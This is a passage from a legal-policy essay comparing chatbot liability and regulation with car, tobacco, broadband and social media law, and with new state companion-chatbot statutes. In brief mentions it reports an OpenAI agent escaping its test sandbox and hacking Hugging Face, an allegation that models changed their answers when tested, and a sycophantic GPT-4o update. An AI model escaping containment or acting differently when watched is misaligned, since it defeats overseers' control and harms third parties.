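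The motions appeared to be undecided in early December 2026. If the suits reach a jury, Florida's rule on dividing fault could matter a great deal. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned a third of the blame for a death involving Tesla's Autopilot to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. The victim, as in Joshi's case, was a bystander. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a store sued over a shooting in its parking lot could not reduce its share by blaming the gunman. The legislature changed that rule for property owners in 2023. If the old rule still applies to other defendants, a jury that found OpenAI negligent couldn't assign most of the blame to Ikner.

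### When the company already knew

The victims of another shooting have stronger evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI had banned her account because of what she wrote, but she opened a second one. Under the vehicle metaphor, this is like getting a new license after the first was revoked. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police.

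OpenAI argues that the cases belong in a Canadian court. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it also denies having the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court created that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976). The company adds that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures may show that the chatbot was well designed, but they also suggest that OpenAI had unusually many warnings about one person.

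A general duty to warn the police would have serious drawbacks. Suppose, using invented rates, that one ChatGPT user in ten million is planning an attack, and that software detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging one harmless user in 10,000. With 900 million users, the software would find 81 of the 90 attackers and flag about 90,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,100 for each attacker found. Reporting them all would overwhelm the police and frighten people away from confiding in a chatbot. A duty that applied only after trained staff had read the chats and judged the threat credible would be far narrower. It would probably cover the allegations about Tumbler Ridge, but not necessarily those about Florida State.

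The same event can also produce two kinds of plaintiff. After a man killed his mother and himself, both estates sued OpenAI, much as a driver and a pedestrian might both sue a carmaker. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) reports that in April 2026 Judge Seeborg let the son's estate proceed in federal court while the mother's case continued in state court. The ruling did not require either court to decide whether OpenAI was liable.

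### Who is driving an AI agent

Ikner pulled the trigger, so he was clearly the driver. It is harder to say who is driving when an AI agent carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization.

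In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its Assistant off Amazon. According to JOLT Digest, the judge distinguished a user's consent from Amazon's authorization, which Amazon had withdrawn. The Ninth Circuit vacated the order on August 4, 2026. The judges wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon.

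The facts complicate that conclusion. The Assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the part of the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Someone who tells it to buy toilet paper is like a taxi passenger, choosing the destination while Perplexity's computers steer. EFF, which supported Perplexity, defends the ruling by arguing that users operate the tool.

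The judges were worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals. But treating the user as the one who accesses the site may also expose users to claims from Amazon, a possibility raised by the law professor Eric Goldman in comments published with McCarthy's post. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much an AI company helps, and to treat it as the responsible party if it helps too much.

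The ruling doesn't help OpenAI much in Florida, because the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its Assistant does. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling* reports that they also left open a different result for more autonomous systems. Mike Masnick's *Negligence stories* in Techdirt describes such a case from 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its restricted environment during tests and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. No user had asked for the break-in and no employee had decided on it, so a law that punishes only intentional access by a person may not apply to anyone.

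Car regulators have been more willing to say that software can drive. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that, for some federal safety standards, it would treat the self-driving system as the driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids the question of who is driving by requiring a responsible company to be named in advance. While an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, and the company answers to the regulator. A similar law for AI agents could make users responsible for what they ask for and companies responsible for how the agent does it. Under such a law, Perplexity, rather than its users, would be responsible for how the Assistant got around Amazon's block.

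### Crash reports for software

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, including those in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company has to report even if it thinks the human driver was at fault, so the agency can learn about a crash before deciding who was to blame.

A San Francisco accident in October 2023 showed how this works with other parts of car law. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi made by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, the company recalled the software in 950 cars, and federal authorities later penalized it for the incomplete reports, none of which required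 a verdict in a lawsuit.

OpenAI did something similar to a recall in April 2025, when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. But the company made that decision itself, and it didn't have to tell a regulator how many people were affected. A rule could require chatbot companies to report every death or serious injury that they learn a user has suffered or caused. It would work best if they also reported how much people use each model. NHTSA's crash reports don't include the miles each company's cars have driven, so a company may have more crashes only because it has more cars.

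### Harm without a crash

A crash happens at a known time and place, and somebody usually calls the police. A user who slowly comes to prefer a chatbot to other people, or whose political views shift a little over a year of conversations, has no such moment to report. An investigator who looked at the last 30 seconds, or even the last day, would find nothing unusual, and the user might feel content. Insurance would not help either, since nobody would file a claim.

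Cars do cause harm of this kind through their exhaust, and crash law never dealt with it. No one with asthma could prove which car was responsible. The United States controls exhaust through the Clean Air Act instead. Regulators limit the grams of pollution a car may emit per mile and test sample vehicles in a laboratory, so nobody has to find a victim or trace an illness to a particular car.

Officials could test chatbots in a similar way, by running thousands of simulated conversations and measuring how often a model discourages users from seeing friends or pushes them toward one political party. But attachment has no agreed unit like grams per mile, and a legal limit on political persuasion would raise First Amendment problems. Companies might also design their chatbots just to pass the tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced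 pollution only during them. Joshi alleges that OpenAI's models may similarly have changed their answers when they detected that they were being tested.

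## When the same technology was put in a different legal category

The United States dealt with car exhaust by adding new rules to its existing rules for cars. Agencies, courts and legislatures have sometimes gone further and moved a whole technology into a different legal category. Cigarettes, internet access and social media all worked much the same after their legal categories changed, so their histories can help separate the effect of a category from the effects of new evidence and new governments.

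### Cigarettes as a drug

For decades the FDA said it could regulate tobacco only when a company claimed it had a medical benefit. In 1996, under Commissioner David Kessler and with President Clinton's support, the agency decided that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it.

The rule that followed was fairly mild, as the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) describes it. Shops could not sell cigarettes to anyone under 18 and had to check the photo ID of anyone under 27. The FDA also banned free samples and branded merchandise, and limited most print advertising to black text on white. Every pack would have carried the words "A Nicotine-Delivery Device for Persons 18 or Older". The FDA focused on the young because 82% of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before turning 18.

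To use drug and device law, the FDA had to show that tobacco companies intended their products to affect the body. It argued that nicotine's effects were so well known that companies must have intended them, that people smoked mainly to get those effects, and that companies designed cigarettes to supply enough nicotine. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the FDA could infer intent when a company made no medical claim. Martin and Peile make an argument similar to the FDA's about ChatGPT Health.

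The FDA lost because the category required much more than the agency wanted. A drug or device can stay on sale only if it is safe and effective for its intended use, and the FDA itself had found that smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. No instructions could make cigarettes safe, so the law would treat them as misbranded. They would also need premarket approval as Class III devices, and the FDA would have no grounds to give it. The agency would therefore have to ban cigarettes. But the six laws Congress had passed on tobacco and health since 1965 all assumed that cigarettes would remain legal, so Justice Sandra Day O'Connor concluded for the majority that tobacco products "simply do not fit" the category.

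The FDA had tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that a ban would be dangerous because it would force addicted smokers into withdrawal or onto a black market. It also compared cigarettes to highly toxic cancer drugs, which are legal. O'Connor answered that a cancer drug does certain patients more good than harm, whereas the FDA had found no safe use for cigarettes. The agency was comparing two policies, but the statute required it to compare a product's benefits with its risks.

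O'Connor called deaths from tobacco "one of the most troubling public health problems" in the country but still held that the agency had no power to act, which is strong evidence that the legal category mattered. The vote was five to four, however. CancerNetwork reports that Justice Stephen Breyer and the three other dissenters thought drug law covered tobacco and would not require a ban, so the majority's reading of the statute was not the only possible one.

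Losing the drug category also mattered less than it might have because cigarettes were already restricted in other ways. Federal grants depended on states banning sales to anyone under 18. In 1998 the largest tobacco companies had settled lawsuits with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to give up billboards and branded merchandise. That settlement gave the states several of the advertising limits the FDA had sought.

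### A category for tobacco

A commentary from LSU Law Center describes the majority opinion as a call for Congress to pass its own law. Congress did so nine years later with the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which created the category "tobacco product". The category covers anything made or derived from tobacco for people to consume, unless it already counts as a drug or device. The act gave the FDA power over sales, advertising and manufacturing, but forbade it to ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero. When a company wants to sell a new tobacco product, the agency has to weigh the effects on the whole population, including people who don't smoke. That is much closer to the comparison the FDA had wanted to make in 1996.

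Congress also told the agency to reissue the 1996 rule with few changes, and the reissued rule took effect in June 2010. Courts struck down its limit on color in advertisements under the First Amendment, but the age checks and most of the other provisions remained in force. The agency was now applying nearly the same rules to the same product, and the evidence about smoking had hardly changed since 2000.

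By 2009, however, Democrats controlled Congress and the White House, and Philip Morris, the biggest cigarette company, supported the bill. Its rivals suspected the bill would protect its lead. The drug category explains why the FDA's rule failed in 2000 and why the agency could not bring it back alone, but not why Congress acted in 2009 rather than in 2001.

### E-cigarettes

E-cigarettes are a cleaner test because the FDA and the importers disagreed about which legal category the same shipment belonged in. In April 2009 the agency refused entry to e-cigarettes from NJOY, calling them an unapproved combination of drug and device. The company replied that it sold them for "smoking pleasure" and made no medical claims. In *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010), all three D.C. Circuit judges ruled for the company. The court held that the FDA could regulate e-cigarettes only as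 tobacco products unless the seller claimed a medical benefit, such as help with quitting.

The product and the evidence were the same under either category, but the consequences were very different. As a drug, an e-cigarette would have needed the FDA's approval before anyone could sell it. The FDA had taken that position in 1987 against Favor, a small tube that, like e-cigarettes, gave off nicotine vapor and was sold without medical claims, and nobody had challenged the agency in court.

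The D.C. Circuit thought the new act would still protect the public, because it gave the FDA broad powers over tobacco products. But the act at first covered only cigarettes, smokeless tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco, and the FDA did not extend it to e-cigarettes until 2016. Federal surveys found that 1.5% of high school students had used an e-cigarette in the past month in 2011, and 16% in 2015.

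If the FDA had won, it could have kept stopping shipments at the border, and fewer teenagers would probably have vaped. But the legal category accounts for only part of the increase in teenage vaping. The agency could have extended its tobacco rules much sooner, and e-cigarettes were also improving and being advertised more widely. Treating them as drugs would also have made adult smokers who wanted a less harmful substitute wait for clinical trials.

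Companies could also design products to fall outside the category. In 2021 the maker of Puff Bar, an e-cigarette popular with teenagers, said it had switched to synthetic nicotine, which is not derived from tobacco. Congress extended the category to cover synthetic nicotine in 2022, and the FDA's *Tobacco Product Regulation* now lists e-cigarettes among the products the agency regulates.

### Broadband as a pipe or a service

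American communications law puts internet access in one of two categories. A telecommunications service carries whatever information the customer chooses without changing it, as a phone line does. An information service lets customers store, retrieve or process information. Companies that sell telecommunications services are common carriers, like railroads. They must charge reasonable rates, treat customers alike, let other networks connect to theirs, and contribute to a fund that subsidizes service. Companies that sell information services have none of these duties.

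Broadband has some features of both a telecommunications service and an information service, so people argued by comparison. In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court majority compared cable internet to a car, because a dealer offers the whole car and not the engine and chassis separately. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought it was more like a pizzeria, which can't claim that it doesn't offer delivery just because it also bakes the pizza. The majority decided the case by finding the statute ambiguous and deferring to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had chosen "information service".

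The FCC then kept changing its mind, as the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) recounts. The main dispute was over net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not block or slow websites or favor those that pay it.

| FCC decision | Category | Net neutrality rules | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service (cable) | None | Upheld the category in 2005 |
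| 2010 | Information service | Adopted | Struck down the main rules in 2014 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Adopted again | Upheld them in 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service | Repealed | Largely upheld the repeal in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Adopted again | Suspended them in 2024 and struck them down in 2025 |

The 2014 and 2016 rulings are the most useful to compare because they came from the same appeals court. In 2014, the court accepted the FCC's finding that broadband companies could threaten the openness of the internet, but it struck down the main rules because they treated the companies as common carriers when the FCC had classified them differently. In 2015, the FCC reclassified them as common carriers and adopted similar rules, which the court upheld in 2016. The technology and the feared harm were much the same, so it was the new category that gave the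 FCC the power to impose the rules.

Other duties depended on the category too. The FCC had barred several companies under Chinese government control from American phone service as threats to national security, but it could not stop them from selling broadband while broadband was classified as an information service. The FCC's *Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet* (2024) ordered them to stop by September 19, 2024, but the Sixth Circuit suspended the whole order seven weeks before that date. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the order, says in *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) that the order would probably also have stopped companies from selling customers' location data without their consent.

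Congress had given the FCC a power called forbearance, which let it leave out rules in its preferred category that it considered unnecessary. In 2024 it left out most of the category's rules, including price regulation. The FDA had no such power over cigarettes. If it could have left out the safety requirement, O'Connor's main argument against the 1996 rule would have failed. The effect of a category therefore depends partly on whether the law lets officials choose which of its rules to apply.

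Broadband also shows that a duty can disappear while the category stays the same. In 2016 the FCC used its new authority to adopt privacy rules for broadband companies, but Congress rejected them the following year, while broadband was still classified as a telecommunications service. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a court has since upheld later FCC data breach rules for phone companies.

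Party politics explains most of the changes. The FCC's votes in 2015, 2017 and 2024 all split along party lines, with Democrats for the telecommunications category and Republicans against it. The agency was open about wanting the powers that came with the category. Its 2024 order argued that "telecommunications service" was the best reading of the statute, but also listed national security, privacy and other goals as separate reasons for the change. The commissioners knew which duties they wanted and compared broadband to a pipe to get them, which reverses the usual account of how a metaphor works.

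In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit held that broadband companies offer only an information service. The Supreme Court had recently told courts to stop deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes, so the judges chose the reading they thought best. The FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). Public Knowledge's *Sixth Circuit Ruling on FCC Authority Threatens Consumer Protections and Open Internet* calls the decision a major setback for consumers.

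The practical loss is smaller than the legal one. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a broadband company that deceives its customers when broadband is classed as an "information service", but not when the company is a common carrier. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and an appeals court upheld it in 2022, partly because the FCC had given up the authority it would have needed to override the state. Companies did not start blocking websites on a large scale after 2018, though California's law and the prospect of new federal rules may have discouraged them.

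### From publisher to careless designer

Social media companies used to defeat most lawsuits over harm to users by invoking Section 230, which shields them from liability for other people's posts. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a mother sued over the death of her son, who had met a drug dealer through a website. She blamed the site's recommendations and email alerts. The Ninth Circuit held that these were tools for publishing what users wrote, so the company was immune.

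Two years later, in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court treated an app's features differently. Three young men had died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour and hit a tree. One of them had just opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displays the user's speed on a photo. Two of the families alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for reaching 100 miles per hour, and that Snap knew or should have known this. A lower court had dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it because the families were suing Snap as a manufacturer, which has a duty to design a reasonably safe product. Snap could have met that duty without changing anything its users posted.

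The two cases differed in their facts as well as their labels. The young man in *Dyroff* was harmed through another user's messages, whereas by the families' account, nobody else's post contributed to the crash. The Ninth Circuit added that the families could not blame Snap for showing the young men photos of their friends speeding. Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, therefore expected the ruling to have little effect, since most alleged design defects cause harm through what users post. EFF also stressed that the claim had to be independent of users' content.

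Goldman's reading of the opinion was reasonable, but his forecast proved too cautious. Snap removed the Speed Filter the following month, and lawyers later filed thousands of suits that blamed the design of social media for harm to young people. The first suit to reach a jury came from a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and avoided particular posts.

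On March 25, 2026, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury assigned 70% of the award to Meta and 30% to Google, which owns YouTube, according to iDrop News' *The Cost of a Like*. Meta's share is $4.2 million, equal to about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue.

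In June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, rejected the companies' requests to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July without stating their arguments. They had raised Section 230 throughout the trial, so the appeals court may have to decide whether courts can treat autoplay separately from the videos it plays.

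The verdict rests on negligence because Kuhl had rejected the product liability claims in 2023. Kaley's lawyers still treated the platforms as products throughout the case, talking about defective features and missing warnings as they would have about a car, but they had to prove that the companies were careless. Getting the platforms out of the publisher category mattered more than whether they then counted as products.

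### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The exact sum depends on conditions, and New Jersey's attorney general put it between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to PPC Land. Even the higher figure is about a month of Meta's revenue. AEI reports that the judge approved the deal and that the four states that had gone to trial first were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, and Florida was still suing, according to Techlicious.

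The states brought most of their claims against Meta under consumer protection and children's privacy law, so they did not rely on product liability either. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026), they accused Meta of designing its platforms to encourage compulsive use, deceiving the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Section 230 is a much weaker defense to the deception claims because a company's false statements about its own safety are its own words.

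Meta's new obligations include a combined two-hour daily limit for young users of Facebook and Instagram, along with "Productive Pauses", according to the Alabama Attorney General. A daily limit restricts dose, as one would expect from a law that treated social media as a drug. Consumer protection law helped the states bring Meta to court, but it had less influence on the remedy, because the parties to a settlement can agree on measures that the law would not necessarily have required.

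In this case too, the evidence and politics changed along with the legal category. In the autumn of 2021, a few months after *Lemmon*, former Meta employee Frances Haugen released internal research suggesting that the company knew Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Attorneys general from both parties then had a popular cause and documents to support it. The science was less clear. Scientific American reports that some studies compare social media's effect to that of gambling, while others find that moderate users are better off than people who don't use it. The leaked documents probably did more than any legal theory to persuade the states to sue and Meta to settle. But if courts had still treated every design feature as part of publishing, Kaley's lawyers might never have shown a jury what those documents said.

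The Alabama Attorney General calls the agreement the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco deals of the 1990s. Like those deals, it got companies to change their conduct before Congress had created a legal category for their products. It also has a similar weakness, because it binds only the company that signed it. Meta (2026) urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, since teenagers who reach a limit on one app can open another. The Tobacco Control Act, by contrast, applies to every cigarette maker, whether or not a state has sued it. The settlement also does not resolve injury claims by individuals and school districts. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) counts thousands of these claims, and in each the plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that they are suing over Meta's design rather than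 its users' posts.

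## Laws written for chatbots and the frames they borrow

Congress gave tobacco its own legal category only after the FDA had failed to fit cigarettes into drug law. State legislators, by contrast, have created a new category, the companion chatbot, without waiting for judges to decide whether a chatbot is a product, a publisher or something else. But drafters may have copied the duties for this category from older laws.

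### The first two statutes

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), gives companies two main duties. They must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

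The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) came into force on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also requires a crisis protocol, but a company must disclose that its chatbot is a machine only if a reasonable person would be misled or if the company knows the user is a minor. Every three hours, it must remind those minors to take a break, and it must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

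California's legislators weakened the reporting rules before they passed the bill. An earlier version, summarized in a California Legislature analysis, would have required independent audits and made companies report how often a chatbot was the first to bring up suicide. The final law has neither requirement. From July 2027, companies must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe their protocols. A high number of referrals could mean that many users are in distress or that the software is oversensitive, and the count doesn't show whether a chatbot brought up suicide first.

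### How definitions decide coverage

New York's first law, the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), applies to AI "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". The system must do so by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. California's law, as the first section explained, depends instead on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs. New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers nearly any generative AI that people can talk to.

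| Law | What a chatbot must do to count | Which research and productivity tools are exempt | Does it cover ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Simulate a relationship by design, in all three ways | Those that companies mainly design and market for such work | Doubtful |
| California, 2025 | Give human-like responses and be capable of meeting social needs | Those that people use only for such work | Probably |
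| New York, 2026 | Give ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language | Those that can't discuss anything else | Yes |

ChatGPT remembers its users and will discuss personal matters for as long as they like. But OpenAI could argue that New York's 2025 law doesn't cover ChatGPT, because it doesn't ask about people's emotions unprompted and is designed and marketed mainly as a work and research tool. How a company describes its product matters under this law, as it does under the intended-use test for medical devices.

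OpenAI would have a harder time arguing that California's law doesn't cover ChatGPT. Many people talk to ChatGPT for company, so it is hard to deny that it can meet social needs, and people clearly don't use it only for productivity. The argument would be even harder to make under New York's 2026 law, because ChatGPT will discuss almost anything.

Broad definitions can also cover chatbots that few people would consider companions. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* describes a hypothetical hotel whose chatbot concierge is so pleasant that guests want to keep talking to it. In California, the hotel could claim the customer-service exemption only if guests used the concierge solely for customer service. Under New York's 2026 law, the hotel would have to make sure the concierge couldn't discuss a guest's divorce.

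A definition that covered only companion apps would miss many of the people it was meant to protect, such as Adam Raine, who was using ChatGPT. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that people often use all-purpose services such as ChatGPT in companion-like ways.

### California's Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stronger California law, Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It is named after Raine, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law uses the 2025 definition of a companion chatbot.

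Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The default settings limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and generally prevent the chatbot from carrying memories from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these settings.

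Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward children, including expressing romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, flattering excessively and discouraging breaks. These rules address emotional dependence directly. They let children, but not adults, sue if a violation causes serious emotional distress, even without physical injury. The gamblers in *De Leon* could not sue without physical injury under New York product law.

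Under the statute, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. This is more lenient than Lecher's account, which says companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. If a company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. That would help a parent like Megan Garcia, who could not see her son's last messages.

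Before the bill passed, legislators removed punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of specified harms to a minor (CalMatters, 2026). The general duty, like product liability and negligence, could have covered dangerous features that no legislator had thought of. The final list is clearer for companies, but legislators will have to amend it when chatbots cause harm in new ways. Injured families can still bring ordinary product claims because the act leaves other laws in place.

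The act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It deletes the 2025 law's special duties to minors without setting a date, and most California laws take effect on January 1 of the following year. The replacement duties don't start until July. Unless legislators correct this, neither law will require companies to send minors break reminders in the first half of 2027. The crisis protocol for all users will remain in effect.

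Independent audits start in 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. If the law had existed earlier, that exemption would probably have covered Character.AI.

### New York's twelve features

New York's second law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, prohibits chatbots from using twelve "unsafe" features with minors, including flattery, personal opinions, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the chatbot is human or has a relationship with the user. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, calling the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the categories are so broad or undefined that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited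 behavior begins".

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether her poem is any good. The reply "I love it" could count as a human emotion, a personal opinion and flattery. Saying "The second verse is weaker" might still count as an opinion. The chatbot could safely explain how the meter works, but that wouldn't answer her question.

One of the twelve features may make children less safe. A chatbot can't use what a child said about their health or personal life in an earlier session, or more than twelve hours ago. If a boy writes on Monday night that he wants to die and asks on Tuesday how many painkillers are in a packet, the chatbot apparently has to ignore Monday's message. California's limit on memory exempts information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's doesn't.

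The law also affects adults. A company can offer the prohibited features only after using an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. An adult's own word is not enough, so adults who don't want to prove their age will get the children's version. This requirement applies even though the law defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18.

New York's identification requirement may not survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites, but it relied on the states' long-standing power to keep sexual material from children. States have no comparable history of protecting children from opinions or flattery. If a court treats a chatbot's output as speech, New York will have to defend making adults identify themselves to receive it.

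### Where the duties came from

These laws take duties from several frames, and from areas of law outside the five.

| Duty | Where it appears | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is a machine | New York 2025, both California laws | Consumer protection law on deception |
| Warn that it may not suit some minors | California 2025 | Product |
| Let injured people sue | Both California laws | Product |
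| Restrict sexual material | Both California laws, New York 2026 | Publisher, through obscenity law |
| Refer suicidal users to a crisis service | New York 2025, both California laws | Health professional |
| Don't diagnose or treat a child without FDA regulation | California 2026 | Medical device |
| Don't imply a professional relationship | New York 2026 | Professional licensing |
| Assess risks before release | California 2026 | Medical device |
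| Remind users to take breaks, or limit their hours | Both California laws | Drug |
| Check ages | California 2026, New York 2026 | Drug, in the sense of alcohol or tobacco |
| Provide a way to report incidents | California 2026 | Drug and vehicle |
| Commission independent audits | California 2026 | Company accounts |
| Limit memory or the sale of personal data | California 2026, New York 2026 | Privacy law |

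Some of the laws show in their text where an idea came from, though a resemblance alone doesn't prove that a drafter copied anything. California lets a chatbot diagnose or treat a child only if its maker designed it for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. This exception adopts an existing legal category in full. The FDA had not authorized any generative AI product for mental health by late September, so no such product can currently use the exception for therapy.

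The drug frame seems to have come to chatbot laws through social media. A California Legislature analysis of the 2026 bill cites the "addictive nature" of chatbots. New York's age checks rely on methods approved under its law against addictive social media feeds. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul presented the chatbot law as building on the feeds law.

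ITIF, the technology policy think tank, considers this copying a mistake. With nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states by August 2026, it warned that companies might face a patchwork of rules that don't protect children. ITIF opposes universal age checks, time limits and warning labels, and thinks legislators are scapegoating sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users. It would rather have parents mark a child's device as belonging to a minor, so apps can detect this without collecting identity documents. It also supports better parental controls and rules for conversations about suicide.

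ITIF is right about time limits. A social media feed may do more harm the longer someone scrolls, but a chatbot can give a suicidal child dangerous advice in the first five minutes. The trials of chatbot use don't support a two-hour limit, and that figure may have come from social media, since Meta accepted the same limit in its settlement with the states.

Its complaint about sycophancy is less convincing. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too flattering, and a rule against a machine praising its user would not have come from social media law. Several other duties seem to come from lawsuits over chatbots. Garcia complained of characters that insisted they were human, and both states now restrict such claims. The old frames have influenced age checks, time limits, warnings and remedies more than they have influenced the specific behavior these laws forbid.

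### Who writes the exemptions

Companies have an interest in how a law defines a chatbot. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a new Oregon law but were more favorable to companies in three ways.

Except for Georgia's, every bill exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could exclude popular ones from Google and Meta. A teenager might then have less protection when talking to a chatbot inside a social media app than when using the same model on its own website. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general, and limited when a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's extra duties applied only to minors with an account, so they would not protect a child who used a free chatbot without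 registering.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives proposed changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, told Transformer that lobbyists supply entire bills and then use other groups to make it look as if the bills have local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions.

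This is good evidence that Google lobbied over the wording, but it doesn't show that Google wrote the bills, since legislators often copy from other states and Oregon's law was an obvious source. There is also a reasonable argument for applying the duties only to users a company knows are minors. Bagchi said companies can't verify age without invading people's privacy, and New York's law shows what happens when legislators accept that loss of privacy.

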